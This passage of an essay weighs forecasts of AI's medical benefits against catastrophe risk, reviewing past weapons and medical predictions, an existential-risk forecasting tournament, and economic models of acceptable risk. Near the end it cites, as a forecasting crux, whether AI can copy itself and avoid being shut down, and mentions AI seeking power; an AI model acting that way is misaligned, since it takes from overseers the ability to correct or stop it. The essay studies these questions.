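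Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do research that has no clear right answer. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. AI's most impressive results in 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In medicine, the final check is a trial in people, which takes far longer.

Optimists reply that sufficiently capable AI would work on the bottlenecks themselves. Amodei expects these bottlenecks to slow AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around more of them over time, for instance by developing laboratory models that better predict what a drug will do in people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that although today's AI needs huge numbers of examples, a superintelligent AI researcher could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person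 does, and that collecting those might take only a few months. Such a method might solve the problem of learning new jobs, but it would help less in drug development, where the missing data often concern what happens to patients years later.

Amodei also argues that medicine is better than most fields at putting inventions to use, because doctors and patients generally want a drug that works. That is true in rich countries, as COVID-19 vaccines showed, but tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year even though it has been curable for decades.

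His own account of politics is the best evidence against his forecast. In June 2026 he complained that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to a "country of geniuses". If faster trials require new laws, they would face the same delay. Regulators can do some things without new laws, such as accepting new markers or reviewing data during a trial, and they acted quickly in 2020, when Covid was killing thousands of people every day. Cancer and heart disease kill more people than that every day but have not produced the same urgency.

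## How past warnings and promises turned out

The best-known warnings from 10 or 20 years ago of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction mostly did not come true, and the best-known medical promises of that time came true late or only in part. These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. A 2022 forecasting tournament gives better evidence because its organizers recorded every forecast in advance.

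### The 2005 survey of weapons experts

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gave their estimates for the next ten years:

| Event within ten years | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| An attack somewhere in the world "involving a nuclear explosion" | 20% | 29.2% |
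| A "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 20% | 32.6% |
| A "major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 15% | 30.5% |
| A terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk of some such attack at "as much as 70%". *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the four had happened almost 20 years later. The chemical case is debatable because insurgents in Iraq added chlorine tanks to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

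An event given a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasts are better judged by how likely they made the actual outcome. A forecast that puts the risk of an attack over a decade at 70% leaves a 30% chance of no attack, while a 10% forecast leaves a 90% chance. Ten years without an attack therefore favor the lower forecast by three to one. If both risks had stayed the same for a second decade, 20 years without an attack would favor it by nine to one (0.9^2 against 0.3^2).

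Booker and colleagues could not work out where the 70% came from. Treating the four median risks as independent gives almost the same figure, 67% (1 - 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6). Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, which may be why he wrote "as much as". He also stressed that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignore such cautions. Even Righetti's review of earlier forecasts gives Lugar's "as high as 50%" over five years as simply 50%.

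The answers suggest that many experts were guessing. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, about three times as many as in the ranges just above and below. People often say 50% when they have no idea, which pushes the average far too high when the event is rare.

The survey was most clearly wrong about the number of new nuclear states, which is easier to count. The median expert expected four more countries to get nuclear weapons within ten years and six within 20. Only North Korea, which held its first test in 2006, has done so since. Just eight of 77 experts predicted fewer than two new nuclear states within ten years, and three of 63 predicted fewer than two within 20. People who overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons this much probably overestimated the risk of attacks too.

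### The commission's warning for 2013

In December 2008, the WMD Commission, which the US Congress had set up, made a more definite forecast in its report *World at Risk*. The commissioners called it "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere before the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". They thought terrorists were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The US director of national intelligence endorsed the forecast within a month.

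The forecast could come true without any deaths, though many people took it as a prediction of mass deaths. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said it rested on a government estimate that would count a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. The commission's chairman, Bob Graham, also interpreted the forecast broadly in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, including chemical and radiological weapons.

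By that standard the forecast arguably came true. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama, a senator and a local judge, though nobody died. If the forecast meant an attack that kills large numbers of people, it was wrong. The commission could have prevented this argument by stating a minimum number of deaths.

The WMD Commission misjudged how soon terrorists would attack, but it was more accurate about the country's defenses. In its *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), the chairman and vice chairman gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. They pointed out that the 2009 flu pandemic had peaked before most Americans could get a vaccine. The country was also poorly prepared for Covid-19 ten years later, when it ran short of tests and masks.

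### A bet that its winner thinks he may have lost

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker argues that very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. Rees replies that rare, extreme events dominate the overall risk, so years of steady improvement prove little.

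Covid-19 killed far more than a million people within the time limit, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 most experts favored an animal origin, in which case Pinker would have won. The two men still agreed to wait because neither thought the evidence was strong enough to settle the bet.

According to the writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win their bet if at least two of 11 public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin of COVID-19 was more likely than not. The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No", so Pinker won. But health agencies rarely publish probabilities about such things, and one of the 11 no longer existed, so the rule mostly tested whether agencies would take a position. Pinker told Ridley he would put the chance of a lab leak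 at 0.6, and acknowledged in *Betting men* (2024) that winning the bet did not settle the scientific question.

Nobody can yet say whether Rees's prediction came true, because the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA concluded, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalyzed existing intelligence rather than found new evidence. Five months later, WHO's advisory group on the origins of diseases reached a different view. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the group's original members say most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they are not certain. Weissman (2026) argues that one of the main papers behind the animal theory contains coding and logic errors.

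### Cures from the genome

When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He expected that doctors would be increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". Clinton gave no date, but Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments about five years later, and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

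Reading genomes became cheap much faster than it became useful to most patients. The project to sequence the first human genome cost $3 billion, but by 2021 sequencing one cost less than $1,000. In 2010, researchers who had followed 19,000 women for 12 years found that 101 gene variants linked to heart disease did not improve predictions of who would get it. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023, for two inherited blood disorders. Many cancer drugs now target particular mutations, but Alzheimer's and Parkinson's still have no cure.

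According to Rees and Pinker, sequencing did not bring the cures that optimists expected mainly because most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of genes. Each gene changes the risk only slightly, so there is no single gene to correct. A few diseases, such as Huntington's, do come from a single faulty gene that doctors could in principle edit. The optimists correctly predicted that sequencing would improve but misjudged what else a cure would require. Amodei's forecast for medicine could fail in the same way if drug trials or missing data turn out to limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does.

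### The end of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

The ten years are now over, and hospitals still want radiologists. In 2025, American radiology training programs offered about 1,200 places, a record, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

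Hinton was partly right about the technology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists helped by AI had to read 44% fewer breast scans and found more cancers. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and the number of scans keeps rising. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if programs had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2017, the country would have missed five graduating classes by 2026, or more than 5,000 radiologists.

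Experts can also greatly underestimate AI's progress. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* points out that AI proved it within weeks. Unlike replacing radiologists, proving a theorem doesn't depend on hospitals, patients and courts. Biosecurity forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. It matched virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they had predicted.

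### A tournament on the end of the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. Participants first answered alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for high and low answers. The organizers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so participants also predicted one another's answers, since accuracy at this might be an early sign of good judgment.

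The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the estimates for engineered pathogens. Only seven biorisk experts answered the question about engineered pathogens in the final survey.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
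| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of debate changed few minds. One participant said replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

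The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members worry a lot about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. When the organizers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Wording probably affects professionals less, but nobody had tested this.

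### How accurate the participants were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, as shown by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
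|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. These machines need factories, cheap power and paying customers, so they can't improve as quickly as AI test scores.

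Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored these rules. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than continuing the trend. A forecaster who departs from a steady trend should therefore have a specific reason.

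The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate for AI.

The four AI results together favor the experts little more than a single result would, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four. Each result was two to four times as likely according to the experts' forecasts, but multiplying the four ratios to get 65 to one would overstate the evidence in their favor. Participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least also largely agreed about the near future. They disagreed about what very capable AI would do, which test scores can't settle.

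### What a record without events can show

Since the Second World War, there has been no confirmed case of humans causing an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. That record is still reasonably compatible with an annual risk as high as 3.7%. If the annual risk is p, the chance of n years without such an epidemic is (1 - p)^n, and over 80 years this chance is 5% when p is 3.7%. Statisticians approximate this upper limit as 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives 3.75% for 80 years.

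The biorisk experts' estimates of 0.3% a year without AI assumptions and 1.5% with highly capable AI are both well below that limit. The chance of 80 years without an event is 79% at 0.3% a year and 30% at 1.5%, so the record is only 2.6 times as likely under the lower estimate. That ratio would reach 20 only after almost 250 years without an event.

Most of those 80 years are also weak evidence about a world with capable AI. If we count only the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the same method rules out just annual risks above 53%. The record is even less useful for human extinction, because no one would be alive to study a record that included it.

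The record may also include a pandemic that began in a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Covid-19 would count if it came from a laboratory. The flu pandemic of 1977, which killed roughly 700,000 people by one common estimate, might count too. Its virus was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so many scientists suspect that it came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory freezer. If just one of these pandemics counts, the conclusion reverses, and the 80-year record favors 1.5% over 0.3% by almost two to one.

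Forecasters in the XPT also disagreed about what to count. Some counted only confirmed attacks or escapes, while others included suspected cases and failed attempts. For the question about laboratory leaks, Williams describes a sensible compromise in which an outbreak counts as 0.3 events if a panel of experts thinks there is a 30% chance that it came from a laboratory. The starting date also matters, because an 80-year record leaves out Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War, which most forecasters counted when they estimated the risk of smaller attacks by states.

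### Warnings that prevent the harm

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The warning was clearly right, because the damage had begun, researchers understood the chemistry, and the trend reversed after people acted.

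In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the US vaccinated more than 40 million people against a feared pandemic. The pandemic never came, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so vaccination can't explain its absence. Researchers later linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralyzing nerve disorder.

The warnings about the Y2K computer bug are harder to judge. Pinker lists them among the doomsday predictions that proved false, but companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before January 1, 2000, which may have prevented serious failures. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, so much of the spending was probably unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed.

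Lugar's own work shows how hard it can be to credit prevention properly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus each held enough nuclear weapons to rank among the world's eight largest nuclear powers. A program created by Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn helped remove them all. This success may be one reason no terrorist has exploded a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't excuse the 2005 experts' forecast, because they knew about it and still gave high estimates.

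The 2008 commission had said that the world must act "decisively and with great urgency" to prevent an attack. In January 2010 its leaders said the risk had kept growing and gave the US an F for its response to biological threats, so they can't easily claim that their warning prevented a biological attack. Counterterrorism may still have helped, since the F was for responding to an attack, not for stopping the attackers.

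If the next decade passes without an AI-assisted biological attack, people who warned of one will face the same question of whether safeguards worked or the warning was wrong. They could make it easier to answer by stating now what evidence they would expect in each case. If safeguards were working, companies would report serious attempts that their filters had stopped, and trials with the filters off would show that AI gives people real laboratory skills. If such trials kept finding no benefit, and freely downloadable models led to no attempts, the warning was probably a false alarm.

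## How to weigh the risks against the benefits

Governments and companies must decide how fast to develop AI before anyone knows which forecasts were right. They can still compare the forecasts step by step:

1. Put the risks and benefits on the same date, condition and unit.
2. Combine the estimates of people who disagree.
3. Compare the expected losses with the expected gains.
4. Allow for what expected values leave out, such as losses that nobody can undo.
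5. Look for measures that help under either forecast, and decide in advance what evidence would change the answer.

### One date, one condition, one unit

Many published figures can't be used in the first step. For example, the Delphi study's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which the University of Queensland (2026) publicized, can't be converted into a number of lives because some of the outcomes they cover involve no deaths.

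LEAP's forecasts are easier to compare because one panel answered questions about harms and benefits under the same two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 with rapid progress, and 1% with slow progress. In the institute's next survey, the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.15 million lower with rapid progress than with slow progress.

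The risk and the disease figures have the same date and condition, but the risk covers the whole period to 2050, while the disease figures cover a single year. If the annual gain grows evenly from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million lives in 2050, the total is ½ × 20 × 1.15 million, or about 11.5 million lives.

### Combining estimates that disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%. An existential catastrophe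 meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%. Another rule uses odds, which are p / (1 - p), and takes their geometric mean:

pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

These odds correspond to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the average.

Averaging makes sense if one group is right about the world and nobody knows which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the overall probability is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with two experts who say 1% and 10%, and a listener who can't tell which one to trust. The average also suits decisions about expected deaths, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability.

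The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone has considered all the evidence and differs only in how to weigh it. It also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both groups see a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each group triples its odds, and the pooled probability becomes 4.9% whether they combine their estimates before or after updating. With an equally weighted average, they get 25% if they combine first and 22% if they update first.

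On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean was slightly more accurate than the average, with a mean squared error of 0.116 compared with 0.122. That is weak evidence about how to settle a dispute over extinction. A single very low estimate can also drag the geometric mean down. If the skeptics had said 0.0001%, the geometric mean would have been 0.05%, while the average would have stayed at 10%. The average has the opposite fault, since it is almost the same whether the lower estimate is 0.12% or zero.

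Averaging is easier to defend here because the two groups started from different views of how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

Equal weights are harder to defend. The organizers recruited the groups for their disagreement and found the worried participants through the study's funder and the effective altruism community, so the groups' equal size is no reason to trust them equally. If the worried group gets only 8% of the weight, the average falls to 1.7%, the same as the geometric mean. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the choice of averaging rule.

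### Comparing expected deaths

UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) have the world passing 9 billion people by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058, which implies about 9.7 billion in 2050. LEAP's forecasts then give

extra expected deaths = (5% - 1%) × 10% × 9.7 billion = 39 million

That is more than three times the 11.5 million lives saved from the three diseases. The result depends heavily on the period:

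| Period | Extra risk with rapid progress | Extra expected deaths | Lives saved from the three diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2036 | 1.8 points | 16 million | 1 million |
| To 2050 | 4 points | 39 million | 11.5 million |
| To 2100 | 8 points | 80 million | 69 million |

The first row assumes a constant annual risk between 2030 and 2050, and the last assumes the health gain stays at 1.15 million lives a year after 2050. Over the next decade, the risk far outweighs this one benefit because the benefit will have barely begun. By 2100 the two are nearly equal.

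The break-even risk is the extra risk at which losses equal gains. For the period to 2050, it is 11.5 million / 970 million, or about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who accepts the health forecast and thinks rapid progress adds less risk than this should expect that progress to save lives overall.

Wider health gains would raise the break-even point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day worldwide, or 62 million a year. If the gain again grows evenly from 2030, rapid progress would have to prevent 3.9 million deaths in 2050 to offset 39 million expected deaths by that year. That is about 6% of today's annual deaths. Gains against the three diseases already account for almost a third of the 3.9 million, and modest progress against cancer and heart disease could provide the rest.

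Counting years of life instead of deaths favors rapid progress even more. If a victim loses 40 years on average, the extra risk to 2050 shortens the average life by 0.04 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.16 years, or about two months. LEAP's median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Even a small part of that gain, if it reached the whole world, would outweigh the two-month loss.

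However, a tenth of humanity is only the minimum death toll in LEAP's question. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected loss would be 1.6 years of life per person, excluding people not yet born. The experts also doubted that health gains would reach everyone. The comparison therefore depends less on the 5% and the 1% than on how many people a catastrophe would kill and how widely the benefits would spread. The panel's published medians don't establish either.

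Using medians can also understate the expected number of deaths. Suppose three forecasters think rapid progress adds 0.1, 4 and 30 points of risk. The median is 4 points, which gives 39 million deaths, but the average is 11.4 points, which gives 110 million. This is a serious concern because, according to Murphy and colleagues, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of all the variation in LEAP's forecasts. The median forecasts for risk and for health may also come from different people.

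The scenarios also don't separate the effects of faster AI progress from those of other causes. If rivalry between states or loose regulation accounts for half of the extra four points, slowing AI down would prevent only 19 million expected deaths. Some of the health gain could also have other causes, such as better government. A ministry can't choose the slow scenario. It can only adopt a policy that makes slow progress somewhat more likely, and that policy may have drawbacks.

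### Growth against the risk of extinction

Expected deaths leave out wealth, and people differ in how much risk they would accept for it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of this choice. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ

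Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the US it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10. Society should then keep using AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5 and society should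 not use AI at all, with either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. It calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

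When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

LEAP's experts expect much smaller gains than Jones assumed. Under rapid progress, they forecast 5% growth instead of about 2%, and a life expectancy of 95 instead of 85, which corresponds to a death rate about a tenth lower. With these values, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 8% for γ = 2 and 6% for γ = 3. Both limits err on the high side, because the formula assumes the gains begin at once, whereas LEAP's growth figure is for 2050 and its life expectancy figure is for 2100. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how one combines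 the estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, since their arithmetic mean of 10% is above both limits and their geometric mean of 1.7% is below them.

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents all future generations. He also acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

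Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option to pause and economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because a society can still grow richer while it waits and take the risk later, when the odds are better. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases the original results had missed.

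### The cost of waiting

People will also die if we wait. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stops aging, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 - x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%.

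The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 - 40/60, or 33%, and if they gained ten, it would be 20%. Anyone who doubts that AI will stop aging can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still reject most of the risk it seems to allow.

Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting for safer AI. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's population. A year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's models require a larger reduction because they use a death rate of one person in 40, or 2.5%, each year. That rate gives the correct average of 40 remaining years, but most people die near the end of that time. The models therefore overstate the deaths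 from a short delay about threefold.

Even so, a delay is the best choice in many of the models. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favors developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. In his analysis, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to wait longer if it fails. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results while rivals catch up. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

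In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes they care mainly about the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a gamble.

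Bostrom says the analysis covers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and immediate death, and he includes a version that assumes moderate risk aversion. But a calculation of what would benefit people can't show that they agree to it. The interests of existing people also conflict, since old or seriously ill people have more reason to want a fast launch than young, healthy people.

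### Irreversible losses and tiny probabilities

Because a society can reverse a decision to delay AI but not an extinction, it has a reason to accept some expected loss to keep its options open. This reason isn't decisive, because deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the value of waiting.

Counting future generations creates another problem because it makes the value of survival enormous. Haggstrom quotes an older paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more, which requires at least 10^16 future lives (10^8 / 10^-8). With stakes that large, a story with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true can outweigh every ordinary benefit. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the decision would depend on who imagined the largest future.

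One way to avoid this is to check whether a policy is still worthwhile if we count only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by this standard. They point out that arguments based on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government can't impose.

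*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. But Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. With a 1% risk over ten years, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of cases and spending nothing was best in 33%.

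Under his main assumptions, no spending is worthwhile once the ten-year risk falls below roughly 0.3%. If we spread the pooled estimates from the adversarial collaboration evenly to 2100, 10% becomes 1.4% per decade, which justifies heavy spending, and 1.7% becomes 0.23%, which is slightly too low to justify any. The answer is just as sensitive to how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured for AI safety, so these results support cheap measures and experiments much better than they support a budget of 15.8% of GDP.

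### Measures that help under either forecast

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a policy. Consider a testing requirement that removes half of the extra risk from rapid progress but delays the gains against the three diseases. The table uses LEAP's four extra points of risk and a skeptic's guess of 0.1 points, and covers the period to 2050:

| Extra risk | Expected deaths avoided | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Lives lost to a one-month delay |
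|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 19 million | 1.1 million | 0.1 million |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 million | 1.1 million | 0.1 million |

A one-month delay is worthwhile on both sets of numbers, but a one-year delay is worthwhile only on LEAP's. Including wider health gains, which these figures leave out, would strengthen the case against delay. Governments can therefore make agreement easier by speeding up tests, for example by training evaluators and building test facilities before a new model is ready.

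Some measures reduce the risks without delaying AI. Vaccine factories on standby and prepared hospitals help in any epidemic, whatever its source, and screening DNA orders adds little delay for legitimate buyers. Better security at AI companies protects the public from stolen models and the companies from losing their investments.

Governments can pursue many of the promised benefits without waiting for better AI. *The case for optimal investment in combating HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria* estimates that the best use of available resources could save 23 million lives from 2027 to 2029. That is twice the 11.5 million lives that rapid AI progress would save by 2050 in the calculation above, but the two figures have different baselines. The three diseases now kill about 2.5 million people a year, so the 23 million must be measured against a world in which much of today's prevention and treatment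 had stopped. Still, the estimate shows how many lives depend on keeping existing programs going, however quickly AI advances.

The two sides of the adversarial collaboration were also closer on policy than you would expect from their forecasts. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Part of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected it by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including harm short of extinction, and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups therefore have reason to support research that makes AI easier to control, though the skeptics have less reason to hurry.

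### What should change a reader's mind

The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after 2030.

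The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates a strong crux with a skeptic whose initial estimate is 1%. There is a 20% chance of a worrying result, which would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and an 80% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the weighted average of their possible later estimates, because someone who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried today.

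Skeptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI seeking power, but theoretical arguments rarely moved them. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI follow human intentions, and would also become less worried if years passed without dangerous abilities appearing. Neither group put much weight on AI's near-term economic effects, so a boom or a wave of layoffs shouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction risk very much.

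A lack of disasters should also lower estimates of the risk. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, with half of that probability falling by 2035. If no such event happens by 2035, the chance of one by the end of 2050 should drop to 45% (0.31 / 0.69), which is noticeably lower but still close to even.

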